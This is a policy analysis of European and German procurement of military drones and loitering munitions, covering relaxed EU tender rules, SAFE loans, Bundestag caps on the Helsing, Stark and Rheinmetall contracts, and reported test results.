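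The war's most famous lesson, to buy cheap, expendable weapons, is the one Germany has followed least. Its loitering munitions cost about €75,000 each. Prus reports that Ukraine uses around 10,000 drones a day, so Germany's reported order for up to 12,000 munitions would last little more than a day at that rate. The comparison is a bit unfair because most of the Ukrainian drones are much smaller, but it shows that Germany is buying precision weapons rather than large numbers of cheap ones.

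Germany has gone further on frequent updates by including an innovation clause in its drone contracts. Max Becker of the German Council on Foreign Relations told DW's *Is Germany investing in the right weapons?* (2026) that the government's understanding of the need for such updates gave him hope. The clause's value depends largely on whether it covers hardware as well as software. In the radio cycle above, developers changed circuit boards and antennas and added spools of cable. A clause limited to software would have helped with little besides terminal guidance, and only if the drone already had a suitable camera and computer.

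The plan to give drones to combat troops early also follows Ukrainian practice. Prus reports that the first drones will go to Germany's brigade in Lithuania, after tests in Ukraine and changes to meet German requirements. Germany plans six drone units of 60 to 250 soldiers each. The first should be operational in 2027 and the last by 2029. At the pace described above, several generations of drones will have passed by then.

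The fourth lesson is to manufacture weapons jointly with Ukrainian companies, so that European production draws on their experience. In September 2026 Auterion Airlogix, a venture between the drone-software company Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Airlogix, began series production of two strike drones, the Seth-X and the Anubis, near Munich. Germany is financing the contract, which industry sources put at about €300 million, according to Großwald's *Auterion Airlogix Begins Seth-X, Anubis Drone Production* (2026). That is about as much as Rheinmetall's first firm orders. Molloy's study includes a photograph from March 2025 of soldiers from Ukraine's Azov brigade with a loitering munition called Seth, so the Seth-X is presumably a later version of a weapon already used in combat.

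Other governments can now buy directly from Ukrainian manufacturers under export arrangements that Ukraine introduced in July 2026. Janes links these arrangements to an initiative with 15 NATO members. Joint production has an advantage over a purchase because the partner's engineers still hear from the front, but it also brings in the partner's supply chain. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that it got its cable from China, as Russia did. Chinese parts count towards SAFE's 35% limit, so a drone that suits the Ukrainian army may need a redesign before another government can buy it with an EU loan. Ukrainian companies are already trying to replace Chinese parts to make their supply more secure.

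### What does not transfer to an army at peace

The Ukrainian system depends on fighting. Units earn points by hitting real targets, and manufacturers improve their drones because an enemy keeps defeating them. An army on exercise in Lithuania has no real targets and no enemy. It can fly drones against its own jammers, but those reflect what its planners think Russia will do. European buyers can easily copy Ukraine's contracts and marketplaces, but without feedback from combat, these might only speed up the purchase of untested products.

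War also changes which failures are acceptable. If a batch of $2,000 drones turns out to be poor, a Ukrainian unit loses some money and can order another make within days. Even an unreliable drone can save lives if the unit would otherwise have none. A peacetime army has time to test, and a faulty warhead would most likely hurt its own soldiers in training. Legal risk also becomes more acceptable in war. Goussac and Boulanin observe that states may knowingly accept weaker governance under acute security pressure. European states are under some pressure, but they do not have Ukraine's excuse for skipping a review.

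A market of 500 companies, many of which will disappear, works for a buyer whose stock lasts a few weeks. An army that keeps weapons for years needs suppliers that will still be there to provide spare parts, training and support. Ukraine itself is moving away from what Molloy calls a "zoo of drones" towards standard, modular designs, so European governments that admire this variety are copying an approach Ukraine wants to leave behind.

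Storing drones is the hardest problem, because an army at peace mostly stores what it buys. Becker argues that it makes no sense to stockpile weapons that will be outdated in months. He would keep enough drones for training and exercises, and pay for industrial capacity that can start mass production within four to six weeks. This is better than filling a warehouse, but somebody has to pay for idle factories, and the parts must be available when every other country wants them too. Ukraine's experience with fibre-optic cable suggests that four to six weeks is optimistic for anything that needs a new component. An army also needs enough stock to fight from the first day of a war until production starts, and that stock will age.

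This is a reason to buy drones in small batches, replace them often, and store slow-changing parts, such as warheads and motors, separately from the radios and computers. It doesn't justify Ukrainian-style certification by the manufacturer, since a peacetime army can test drones better if it needs fewer of them.

### Will drones stay dominant?

Pistorius has said, with good reason, that nobody can know whether drones will be as prominent in future wars. Ukraine turned to drones partly because it lacked other weapons. Becker points out that NATO has very different equipment and is preparing for very different scenarios. He thinks tanks and artillery still matter for taking and holding ground. Defences are also improving. Ukraine intercepted 92% of Russia's Shahed-type long-range attack drones in May 2026, according to Molloy, and both sides have learned to hide from small drones, jam them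 or shoot them down. A government that spent its whole budget on today's attack drones could find them outdated, as could one that spent it on jammers in 2023.

Molloy argues that the shift to drones is structural. Their use has grown in every year of the war, although analysts expected them to be a passing or supplementary weapon. She cites estimates that small drones cause 60–70% of Russia's equipment losses and about 80% of casualties. When jamming threatened them, developers found a way around it within months. Some of the best defences against drones are other drones, such as the interceptors that Ukraine uses against Shaheds. Drones have also had an effect beyond the trenches, with Ukrainian strikes hitting at least 15 Russian oil refineries between January and May 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* credits drones with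 turning the war in Ukraine's favour.

These figures are stronger evidence about this war than about another one. The 80% is drones' share of the casualties that Ukraine inflicted with the weapons it had. With more shells and a large modern air force, that share would probably have been lower, even if drones had killed just as many people. Andreas Schwarz, a Social Democrat in the Bundestag, told DW that nobody at the Ukrainian defence ministry asked him about Leopard tanks or Taurus missiles when he visited in July 2026. Officials there wanted help with drones, ammunition, IT and satellites. But he too thinks Germany will always need tanks, though perhaps not as many.

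Molloy's case is stronger on the pace of change than on any particular type of drone. Interceptors, cables and terminal guidance have all spread quickly, and a better defence could displace some of them just as quickly. For a procurement agency, the doubt and the answer to it both support much the same purchase: a modest number of drones now, a contract that lets it switch models, and suppliers who can expand. Germany's framework contracts roughly fit this description, but they still tie the army to three suppliers and their designs. A Ukrainian unit unhappy with its drone can choose another from the catalogue.

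## Which purchasing rules have been relaxed to buy faster?

A Ukrainian unit can change its drone supplier within days, while a European ministry must normally invite offers, compare them and be ready to defend its choice if losing bidders challenge it. The EU, NATO and several governments have loosened such rules since 2022, most of them in the past two years.

### Is slowness itself a danger?

The European Commission makes the official case for speed in its *EU Defence Industry Transformation Roadmap* (2025). It argues that ministries, companies and EU institutions still work by peacetime procedures, and that "risk-taking should become the new normal". Its model is Ukraine, where young companies deliver drones and software within weeks. It also cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that AI navigation raised drones' hit rate in Ukraine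 from 10–20% to 70–80%. If that is right, a unit that used about seven drones per hit now needs one or two. An army that gets the upgrade two years late leaves its soldiers more exposed for those two years, and nobody records the resulting casualties as a procurement failure. Delay also weakens deterrence, because an enemy considering an attack will look at the weapons in service and ignore those still under evaluation.

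Csernatoni (2026), a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, argues in *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech* that Europe is spending money before agreeing on what it is for. Csernatoni accepts that Europe needs its current projects on drones and air defence, but objects that the EU has not worked out what kind of war they are for, how much autonomy it wants in weapons, or who will answer for their use. AI leaves less time for human judgement, so Europe could end up with forces that fight at machine speed before it has decided how to oversee them. The European Court of Auditors has a similar concern, that the EU has no effective top-down planning to prevent duplication and gaps.

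The objection to rushing technical requirements probably doesn't apply equally to all weapons. It is weak for artillery shells, whose purpose is well understood, but much stronger for targeting software, where rushing the requirements also means rushing a decision about human control.

The reforms differ a good deal in what they give up for speed.

| Reform | Old rule | New rule | Status, December 2026 | Check affected |
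|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU tender threshold | EU procedures from €443,000 for goods and services | From €2 million | Adopted; national laws must follow | Competition for smaller contracts |
| Joint purchases in the EU | Usually a public call for offers | No call if three or more states buy together, until 2031 | Adopted; national laws must follow | Competition |
| Factory permits | National deadlines | At most 102 working days, then automatic approval | Adopted | Environmental and safety review |
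| SAFE loans | At least two countries buy together | One country could buy alone until 30 May 2026 | Window closed | Agreement with a second buyer |
| Drones under the Ukraine loan | Usually a public call for offers | Exemption from tendering | In use | Competition |
| AGILE | Annual calls under the EDF | Funding decision in four months, fielding within three years | Proposed | Time to assess projects |
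| German acceleration law | Orders split into lots; appeals could hold up contracts | Fewer lots, weaker delaying effect of appeals | In force | Access for small firms, court review |
| Britain's Integrated Procurement Model | Full requirement before fielding | Early version first; ceilings of five and three years | In force since 2024 | Some testing moves to after fielding |
| NATO's rapid adoption plan | No common time limit | New technology in service within 24 months, as a general aim | Political commitment since 2025 | Time for testing |

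### The EU's new tender rules

The Defence Readiness Omnibus is a package of two EU regulations and a directive. The Commission proposed it in June 2025, and the Council adopted it on 9 October 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light to laws boosting EU defence industry* (2026). The directive amends parts of the 2009 law on defence tenders. The details below come from the text negotiators agreed in June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

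The Commission had asked to raise the threshold above which goods and services need an EU-wide procedure to only €900,000, according to the law firm CMS (2026), but governments and Parliament raised it to €2 million. A ministry can now buy 26 loitering munitions below the threshold at the average German price of €75,000, up from five under the old limit. At the Ukrainian average of €2,100, it can buy about 950 drones instead of 210. That is enough to equip a battalion for a serious trial, and it gives a peacetime army something like the freedom Ukrainian units have to experiment. General principles such as transparency and equal treatment still apply to these small purchases. The change does not help with Germany's big drone contracts, because the law counts a framework contract at its maximum value, so an agency cannot get under the threshold by placing many small orders.

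The exemption for joint purchases is larger. Until 2031, three or more member states that buy identical or nearly identical equipment can negotiate with one company without publishing a notice first. Other companies then have no chance to offer something better. Three ministries must still agree on one product, but this only partly replaces the check that competition would provide.

A ministry that drops competition may avoid less than three weeks of compulsory waiting. In a standard restricted tender, where companies first apply and the agency then invites some of them to bid, the law requires at least 37 days for applications and 40 for offers, or eleven weeks in total. In urgent cases, it allows ten days for each. Real tenders take much longer because companies have to write offers and officials have to read them, but negotiating with a single supplier also takes time. For a weapon that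 will be in service for years, giving up competition looks like a bad trade in most cases.

A less visible change concerns what counts as a "crisis". The 2009 law already let a ministry skip the public call when a crisis made even the short deadlines impossible to meet. The new text explains that a crisis can continue and change long after the event that set it off. A ministry could therefore cite the war in Ukraine to skip the call many years after 2022, which would bring the emergency exception close to being a normal way to buy.

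Other parts of the directive speed up purchasing with few trade-offs. A "dynamic purchasing system" is an electronic list that any qualified company can join at any time. The agency normally decides on an application within ten working days. Once the system is running, the agency can ask all the listed companies for offers at ten days' notice. The system is meant for products already on the market, which could include simple drones. It is the part of the package most similar to Ukraine's online marketplace, and it lets companies keep competing after the first contract.

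Framework contracts, by contrast, may now last ten years instead of seven. Radio control of small drones changed several times in three years, so a ministry could easily spend most of a ten-year contract tied to the wrong supplier. The new rules on changing contracts help somewhat. A ministry may alter a contract without a new tender if the original terms clearly provide for the change and the contract's overall nature stays the same. This gives innovation clauses like Germany's a firmer legal basis. Changes need no such clause if they stay below both €2 million and 10% of the value of a supply contract. For Rheinmetall's first orders of about €298 million, the €2 million limit applies, which is less than 1% of the price. These rules cover only the contract, so national authorities still decide whether a retrained model needs new tests.

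It is too early to credit the directive with speeding up any purchases. Member states have 12 months from its entry into force to pass national laws and 15 months to apply them, so the slowest will apply them from about the beginning of 2028. By then the reform will have taken more than two and a half years.

Outsiders may also struggle to find out whether the law worked, because it suspends until the end of 2030 the annual statistics on defence contracts that governments send to the Commission. The Commission must still review the law's effects by 1 January 2031. The sceptics also have a point about purpose. Parliament and the Council agreed on how to buy faster but not on whether tenders should favour European suppliers, and left that question to a later review, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament negotiators agree on intra-EU transfers*. The Good Lobby, a campaign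 group, objects mainly to the package's looser controls on moving arms within the EU in *The EU Defence Omnibus is now law* (2026), but those controls belong with the export rules.

### Permits for factories

The omnibus also speeds up permits for projects such as new or larger arms factories. Authorities have 42 working days to decide after receiving a complete application, which they can extend to 102 in exceptional cases, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament supports new defence readiness measures* (2026). If they miss the deadline, the permit is approved automatically, and they have eight working days to notify the company and set out any requirements. National law may rule out automatic approval where there is a grave risk to human health or national security.

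This reform addresses a delay that has held up weapons. The European Court of Auditors notes that in March 2023 the EU promised Ukraine a million rounds of artillery ammunition within 12 months. European factories had made 300,000 to 400,000 shells in all of 2022, and the millionth round arrived in November 2024, eight months late. Faster tenders would not have overcome the factories' lack of capacity.

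The weak point is automatic approval when a deadline passes. It applies whether an application is delayed because nobody has opened it or because an inspector has found a problem with the explosives store, so an understaffed office could approve a warhead plant that it never examined. The risk depends on how carefully governments write their exceptions, and there is no track record yet to show how well they work.

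### Buying alone with SAFE, and buying for Ukraine

The EU designed SAFE to make countries buy together, but allowed them to buy individually for a year. According to CMS's *SAFE program to strengthen European defence capabilities*, the regulation also presumes that purchases are urgent, so a ministry can use a faster procedure without proving an emergency.

Poland took full advantage of this exception, which clearly worked as a way to get contracts signed quickly. It signed 62 contracts worth about PLN 120 billion (€28 billion) with its own industry by the deadline, according to Grosswald's *Poland Closes First SAFE Contracting Phase at About PLN 120 Billion*. That is two thirds of Poland's programme and almost a fifth of the entire EU scheme. Most of the money went to conventional equipment, such as infantry fighting vehicles, howitzers and above all 155 mm ammunition. Twelve of the deals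 were amendments to existing contracts.

The deadline for SAFE defence loans can also distort purchases, because a supplier has little reason to lower its price if it knows the buyer will lose cheap credit once the deadline passes. As 30 May approached, Romania's defence ministry warned that the state should not sign a contract "merely to meet a calendar deadline" (Defence Industry Europe, *Romania’s SAFE defence loan faces contract deadline pressure*).

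Relaxing the rules has come at the expense of cooperation, which was already weak. EU members bought only about 18% of their defence equipment jointly in 2021, against a benchmark of 35% that they set in 2007, according to the European Court of Auditors. The European Defence Agency has not reported the share consistently since 2022 because governments send incomplete data, so it is unclear whether the new money has raised it. SAFE did get contracts signed, but the single-state purchases support Csernatoni's view more than the Commission's, because a scheme meant to promote joint buying suspended that aim for its busiest year.

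Dumitrescu's *Romanian government publishes list of SAFE-financed contracts* reports that later purchases are meant to involve a second country. On 2 December, The Brussels Times' *Nine nations seek record defence funding in EU's Security Action plan* (2026) reported that nine states had asked for €12.1 billion of the unspent loans. About three quarters of that is for their own armed forces, and these purchases may give a first idea of how much slower it is to buy with a partner.

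The tendering exemption for drones bought under the Ukraine Support Loan is easier to defend, because the buyer is at war and its soldiers already use many of the products. The first drone money went out about half a year after member states authorised the loan, which is fast for the EU. But Ukraine now allows purchases without a tender and on the maker's own quality certificate, which means that products bought this way are first tested independently when soldiers use them at the front.

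### Time limits in Germany, Britain and NATO

Germany passed a first law to speed up military procurement in 2022 and a broader one that took effect in early 2026. German agencies normally have to split a large order into lots so that smaller companies can bid for a part, and a losing bidder's appeal can hold up the contract. The new laws make it easier to order everything from one supplier and harder for a losing bidder to delay the contract in court. They also allow advance payments, which help start-ups with little capital but increase the state's loss if the company fails. Ordering everything from one supplier may hurt the same start-ups, because they can rarely supply a complete system.

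Germany's purchase of loitering munitions suggests that signing the contracts was not the main obstacle. Nine months after the Bundestag's budget committee approved the first contracts, the weapons were still in qualification, even though the Bundeswehr had overlapped some steps. Awarding contracts faster cannot help much when the Bundeswehr still has to find out whether the drones do what the company promised. So far, Germany's record supports the Commission's side less than the speed of the contracts would suggest.

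Britain's Integrated Procurement Model, which introduced the three- and five-year ceilings and made spiral development the default, moves some of the proof to after the first version is in service, rather than removing a particular check. This works well for a radio that soldiers can use while engineers improve it. It is more dangerous for software that classifies targets, because whether the first version is usable at all depends partly on its error rate. A project manager with a fixed end date will also be tempted to lower the standard for what counts as "minimum". The model dates from 2024, so no five-year project will reach its deadline before 2029. The digital targeting web, due in 2027, will be an earlier test of whether the ceilings hold.

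The Commission's proposed AGILE scheme would put €115 million into new defence technology, decide on funding within four months and aim to get the results to soldiers within three years. The Commission can meet the four-month deadline by itself if it has enough staff to read the applications. The three-year target depends on national armed forces, which have to test the product and then order it. It is sensible to accept failed projects in a small scheme, but AGILE has no results that could answer the sceptics' argument.

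NATO's Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which allies agreed at their summit in The Hague in June 2025, aims to bring new technology into service generally within 24 months. It is a political commitment and changes no procurement law. At the pace of Helsing's trials, the flights needed to calibrate an AI weapon like the HX-2 would alone take the full 24 months. An ally can meet the target with such a weapon only if it conducts test flights far more often or relies on a simulator for much of the evidence.

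### Which delays protected something?

The European Court of Auditors blames slow deliveries mainly on years of underinvestment, low production rates and long manufacturing times, and warns that materials, components and skilled staff may also run short. Almost none of these causes are procurement rules, though the paper is a review of mostly public information, not a full audit. Waiting for factory capacity provides no safeguard, and only the permit law, among the reforms here, addresses it directly.

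Duplicate paperwork is the other source of delay that governments can cut with little downside. The omnibus does this by letting one country join another's existing framework contract without repeating the tender, and by giving each company a single contact point for its factory permits. I see no good argument against either change.

Competition rules are a harder case, and most of the new exemptions waive them. A competition takes weeks or months, but it gives a ministry a second supplier to turn to and a price to compare. Both matter more for AI than for ammunition, because another factory can make a shell from the same drawing, but nobody else can retrain a company's model without its code and data.

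None of the reforms abolishes independent testing or the Article 36 review, and the EU cannot exempt a state from that review. The reforms put indirect pressure on both, because an army that fields a new software version every few months may need its testers and lawyers to examine several versions in the time they once had for one. More test ranges, engineers and weapons lawyers would shorten the delays from testing and review without weakening the safeguards, but ministries would first have to find the people, which changes to tender law cannot do for them.

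## How did Germany buy its first one-way attack drones?

German politicians argued for years about whether the Bundeswehr should have armed drones. They argued mostly about the Heron TP, a large reconnaissance drone leased from Israel that can carry missiles. In December 2020 the Social Democrats (SPD), then the junior partner in government, refused to arm it, and the Bundestag agreed only in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The budget committee was still clearing weapons for the Heron TP on 4 November 2026, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5 Billion* (2026).

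Germany took ten months to get from the first test contracts for loitering munitions to parliamentary approval. AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026) attributes Germany's change of mood to the Russian threat and the heavy use of drones in Ukraine. IMI, a German anti-militarist research group, thinks it matters less whether the drones work than that their makers proved them in a real war, with company staff on site.

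It is a little odd that the decision was so easy, because loitering munitions, the newer weapon, raise harder questions about human control than the Heron TP does. A crew picks the Heron TP's targets, while a loitering munition carries software that proposes them. But according to press reports, the dispute in February 2026 was about money and one American investor.

### The plan of 2025

On 17 April 2025 the Bundeswehr announced that it had signed two contracts for loitering munitions, Fiorenza reports. Calibre Defence identifies the drones as Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus. The Bundeswehr bought them for testing and planned to evaluate both by the end of the year. It intended Panzerbrigade 45, the German brigade in Lithuania, to be the first user, and the budget committee had set aside €150 million for a first capability there.

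The schedule slipped, and in December Table.Media's *Procurement* (2025) reported that the decision on a contract of around €900 million would come early in 2026. That is about what three suppliers would cost at €300 million each, but one of the three, Rheinmetall, had failed to produce a working demonstrator for the Bundeswehr's tests.

The ministry went ahead with the two start-ups, Helsing and Stark. The Financial Times obtained the documents the ministry sent to the budget committee, and the drone news site DroneXL (2026) summarised them. Each company would get a first order of €269 million. Options could raise Helsing's contract to €1.46 billion and Stark's to €2.86 billion, for a total of about €4.3 billion, eight times the combined first orders.

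### What the budget committee approved

The German defence ministry needs the budget committee's consent for any contract worth more than €25 million. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 30. Sitzung* (2026), the agenda for the sitting of 25 February, lists two framework contracts for the series purchase of medium-range loitering munitions. It doesn't include the companies or the prices, and one of the two submissions is marked as restricted. osna.fm's *German Bundestag Approves €150 Million to Procure Loitering "Kamikaze" Drones* apparently reached its headline figure by treating the €25 million threshold as the price of each of six projects.

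The governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted for both contracts, while the Greens and the Left criticised them (Connor and Shelton 2026, *Germany news*). But the committee attached conditions.

The best-known condition is the €1 billion cap per company, which only a new vote can lift. The motion warned of "de facto budget commitments" running to billions over many years, according to DroneXL, which cites Reuters. The state need not use a framework contract's full value, but an army that has trained on one drone and bought its launchers will be reluctant to switch, so the state can easily end up spending most of a high maximum.

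The ministry must also report to parliament on the purchases before it gets approval for more, according to StratPost's *German MPs Approve €540M Drone Buy*. The information MPs receive this way comes from the ministry that wants the drones.

The state can leave the contract if a drone fails qualification. *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026) describes how the later Rheinmetall deal sets milestones and lets the ministry withdraw at its own discretion if the company does not supply the required proof. This limits future losses, but whether the state would also recover money it had already paid depends on the detailed terms.

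The strictest condition is that the Bundeswehr may buy series drones only after qualification. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* puts the first orders at 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtuses, which are quantities for a brigade rather than for testing. Since the firm orders in November 2026 covered only munitions for qualification, most of the first €269 million per company was presumably still pending.

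### Does the cap include the first order?

Press reports of the vote differ on whether the €1 billion limit includes the first order. Defense News wrote that options could add €1 billion to each deal, which would allow about €1.27 billion per company. AFP, citing the SPD's Andreas Schwarz, describes a cap on each company's maximum order volume, and Table.Media describes a cap on the contracts themselves. The Bundestag's agenda doesn't settle the question because it dates from six days before the vote and lists no conditions. Schwarz's version is much more likely, since he sits on the committee. A maximum order volume would include the first order, which would leave the ministry about €730 million per company for further orders.

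It is less clear whether an order within the cap needs another vote. Table.Media mentions a vote only for orders above the cap, while Großwald's article on the approval says parliament votes on every order. The next item on the agenda is the first order under an existing framework contract for thermal imaging devices. The ministry submitted that order separately because it was worth more than €25 million. If the ministry treats drones the same way, any order above €25 million will go to the committee, even if it is within the cap.

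Stark was still citing a framework of €2.9 billion in September 2026. According to Großwald's *STARK Says the First Virtus Deliveries Go to the German Brigade* (2026), this figure does not appear in the Bundestag record. It is almost certainly the €2.86 billion from the ministry's February documents, rounded up. The committee limited what the ministry may order but did not necessarily lower the contract maximum. Tassev's *Frische Milliarden für Rheinmetall* (2026) reports that the ministry must make a new request for orders above €1 billion, which only makes sense if the contracts allow for more. Stark's figure and the committee's limit can therefore both be right, but the first order was less than a tenth of €2.9 billion.

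The table shows how far each step takes the state's spending. The amounts are running totals, so each row includes the rows above it.

| Step | What the ministry needs first | Helsing | Stark | Rheinmetall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions for qualification | Approval of the framework | Part of €269 million | Part of €269 million | Part of about €298 million |
| Full first order | A pass in qualification | €269 million | €269 million | About €298 million |
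| Further orders up to the cap | Report to parliament, possibly a vote | €1 billion | €1 billion | €1 billion, if the same cap applies |
| Orders above the cap | New vote | €1.46 billion | €2.86 billion | €2.4 billion |

The three first orders add up to about €836 million and the contract maximums to about €6.7 billion. If Rheinmetall's contract has a cap, as Tassev expected before the vote on it, the ministry could order up to €3 billion without breaking any cap. If it has none, the ministry could order up to €4.4 billion. Schwarz told AFP about a planned programme of about €9 billion over several years, but no contract covers it.

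### The third supplier

In the week before the February vote, the ministry told MPs that Rheinmetall would get no contract for now because its test results were "not yet sufficient", according to osna.fm's *German Defence Ministry Says Peter Thiel's Minor Stake Won't Halt 540 M€*. Eight weeks later, on 15 April, the committee approved a framework for Rheinmetall's FV-014. The ministry said all three manufacturers had proved the necessary maturity in company and Bundeswehr tests. Rheinmetall had shown the drone to a "potential NATO customer" in February, so it may have caught up, or the ministry may have become less demanding. The public statements do not make clear which.

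The three drones do much the same job in different ways. Unlike the HX-2, the Virtus takes off vertically and can land, so soldiers can reuse it in training. Stark (2026) gives its range as more than 130 km. Janes reports that the FV-014 has a 4 kg warhead, flies up to 100 km and can stay in the air for 70 minutes. The first order placed with Rheinmetall covers ground stations and about 2,500 drones, and the company will initially train the soldiers.

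The ministry gives two main reasons for having three suppliers. One supplier may never reach series production, and an enemy who finds a way to defeat one type of drone should not be able to defeat all of the army's drones. The second reason is the stronger one for AI weapons, as long as the three companies' software fails in different ways. If all three drones lose their target in the same smoke, having three types adds little protection. The drawback is that the army needs three sets of spare parts and training courses.

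Schwarz told Defense News that having three suppliers would let politicians steer later money to the best products. But he also said, "we want to treat everybody equally", and in the first round the companies received nearly equal orders, even though the Virtus had missed its targets in trials in October 2025. Real competition therefore starts with the second orders and will need test results that allow a fair comparison.

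### Testing and training at the same time

Armed forces normally test a weapon before training soldiers on it, but Germany does both in parallel to save time. According to Tassev, who cites the magazine Der Spiegel, defence minister Pistorius waived the usual development and trial cycles, and soldiers are to test and improve the drones together with the companies.

For example, if qualification took nine months and training took six, an army that did one after the other would need 15 months. An army that started training in the fourth month would need only nine. But if the drone failed qualification in the eighth month, soldiers would have spent almost five months training on a weapon they would never get, and the army would have to start again with another drone.

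The soldiers also risk learning habits that a later software version makes wrong. If an update changes how the drone searches an area or shows the operator less, crews need retraining, and the drone may no longer make the errors they learned to expect. Practising without live warheads reduces the physical danger but does not reduce this risk.

The companies have to invest before they know whether they will sell, and a company is left with its factory if the ministry withdraws. Stark has promised to deliver several thousand drones within two years of passing qualification, which it could hardly do if it waited until then to build up production. Rheinmetall planned series production in Neuss from May 2026, according to Großwald. Shephard Media's *Bundeswehr launches loitering munition spending spree with $2.16 billion unassigned* (2026) reports that the company's qualification was due to begin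 in the second quarter of the same year.

The state's right to withdraw may become harder to use as the deadline approaches. Carsten Breuer, the chief of defence, requires the drones to be operational in Lithuania by 2027. If the ministry had only one supplier and rejected its drone a few months before then, the brigade would have none. With three suppliers, the ministry can drop one and still equip the brigade. This makes its threat to cancel a contract more believable, which is probably the greatest short-term benefit of the extra contracts.

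It is hard to say how much time the method has saved, because the same purchase can't be repeated in the normal order. If the first deliveries arrive at the end of 2026 as planned, the purchase will have taken about 20 months from the test contracts, which is within NATO's general aim of 24. Part of that time was spent on the award itself, which parallel training cannot shorten.

### Peter Thiel's stake in Stark

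Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, owns part of Stark through his firm Thiel Capital. He supports President Trump and has made remarks hostile to liberal democracy. Jeanne Dillschneider, a Green MP, said he "openly rejects our democracy" and complained that the government could not explain his influence at Stark. Her colleague Sebastian Schäfer suggested that the company replace him with another investor.

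Pistorius said he shared the concerns, and drew a line between a shareholder with operational influence or a controlling minority and one with a single-digit percentage and no say. The ministry then sent MPs a paper with these assurances:

- Thiel holds less than 10% and has no seat on the board.
- He has no special rights that would let him see or influence daily business.
- No shareholder may access the technology or influence research and product decisions.
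- If his stake were to pass 10%, the state's investment controls would apply and it could stop a further increase.

Confidentiality clauses also restrict sensitive information to people who work directly on the contract. The CDU/CSU had been less worried than the ministry from the start, according to Table.Media's *Combat drone procurement* (2026), and on the day of the vote Pistorius said there were "absolutely no concerns". Großwald's view that the committee's cap was partly an answer to the quarrel seems doubtful, because the motion did not mention Thiel, as DroneXL notes, and the same cap applies to Helsing.

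The assurances deal well with formal control, but they rest largely on Stark's own written statement and cannot rule out informal influence, for example through other investors a well-connected shareholder brings in. Focusing on one man also looks too narrow. Stark's backers include In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, and a link to a foreign intelligence service seems at least as relevant to who might see the technology. A week before the vote, Table.Media's *Defense* (2026) reported that the ministry was planning an internal meeting on the risks of American investors in general.

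### The position in December 2026

The Virtus passed its trials with live warheads at the end of August, and the HX-2 passed in mid-November, Großwald reports. Stark opened a site in Lithuania in early November, according to hartpunkt's *Näher an die Truppe* (2026). On 20 November the procurement agency still planned to make the first deliveries and start training troops before the end of the year, according to Höller. Rheinmetall's drones should arrive in the first half of 2027, and the brigade is due to be fully operational by the end of 2027.

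If the HX-2 and the Virtus pass the rest of their qualification, the ministry can order series drones, and parliament's remaining checks will be the reports and the cap. According to Großwald's *Signal No. 153 · Twelve approvals under the 25-million line* (2026), the chairman of the Bundestag's defence committee proposed abolishing the €25 million approval rule, which gives the budget committee its power over these contracts, on 24 September 2026. The budget committee passed all twelve contracts before it that day. Its vote can still be more than a formality, since it approved the drone contracts but limited what the ministry could spend. If the rule were abolished, the existing caps might survive, but the committee would lose the vote it uses to attach conditions to new purchases.

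## Do the drones hit their targets, and what do the tests prove?

The German army can place series orders for loitering munitions only after they pass qualification, so the value of its contracts now depends on test results. Helsing's HX-2 hit nearly every target on test ranges, but only about a third of its targets at the Ukrainian front. Stark's Virtus missed its target in all four reported attempts in October 2025, then passed its live-warhead trials ten months later. The two drones' combined public hit counts cover 52 attempts, while Germany's first orders cover about 6,500 drones.

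### Munster and Kenya, October 2025

The Bundeswehr tested the HX-2 and Virtus drones at Munster in northern Germany. The HX-2 reportedly hit its target in all 17 launches and the Virtus missed twice, according to Kohanets and Frolova in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. The Jerusalem Post, citing witnesses who spoke to the Financial Times, reports that one Virtus veered off course, its battery caught fire and the wreckage fell into woodland.

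Days later the British Army tested both companies' drones in Kenya, during an exercise called Haraka Storm. Startups can rarely fly such weapons in European airspace because of the risk to people below. Stark brought four drones and launched two, and both missed "considerably", according to a source in Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*. Another battery caught fire, though accounts differ on whether this happened in the air or on impact. The crews worked in 35-degree heat and torrential rain. Helsing says its hit rate in Kenya was close to 100%, without giving a count.

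A Stark spokesperson replied that both trials were experimental and that the company had successfully flown more than a dozen missions in Kenya, according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. The Kenya claim can be true despite the two misses, because a Virtus can land again and a flight without a strike may count as a successful mission. Several of Stark's competitors also defended the company to Resilience Media, but they had an interest in doing so because one startup's failure can make ministries wary of the others.

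In December 2025 Carsten Breuer, the German chief of defence, said that both drones had hit more than 90% of their targets in recent tests. This is hard to reconcile with the October flights, in which Stark's Virtus missed four times in a row. A drone with a 90% hit rate would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing that. Either Stark had fixed the Virtus within weeks or Breuer's figure left out the October flights.

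### At the Ukrainian front

The HX-2's poor results became public through two leaks. The first was a German defence ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025, which Bloomberg obtained and Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026) summarises. In front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, only 25% of the HX-2s launched successfully. Three people blamed mechanical problems with the catapult. The presentation does not seem to make clear how many launches the regiment attempted, so the 25% could be based on very few attempts.

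The drones in that test were also missing some of the AI they were supposed to have for navigating to the area, finding the target by camera and making the final dive. Five people told Bloomberg that jamming near the front cut the link between Helsing's drones and their operators. The missing software was meant to solve that problem, so the test shows little about how well the finished AI works.

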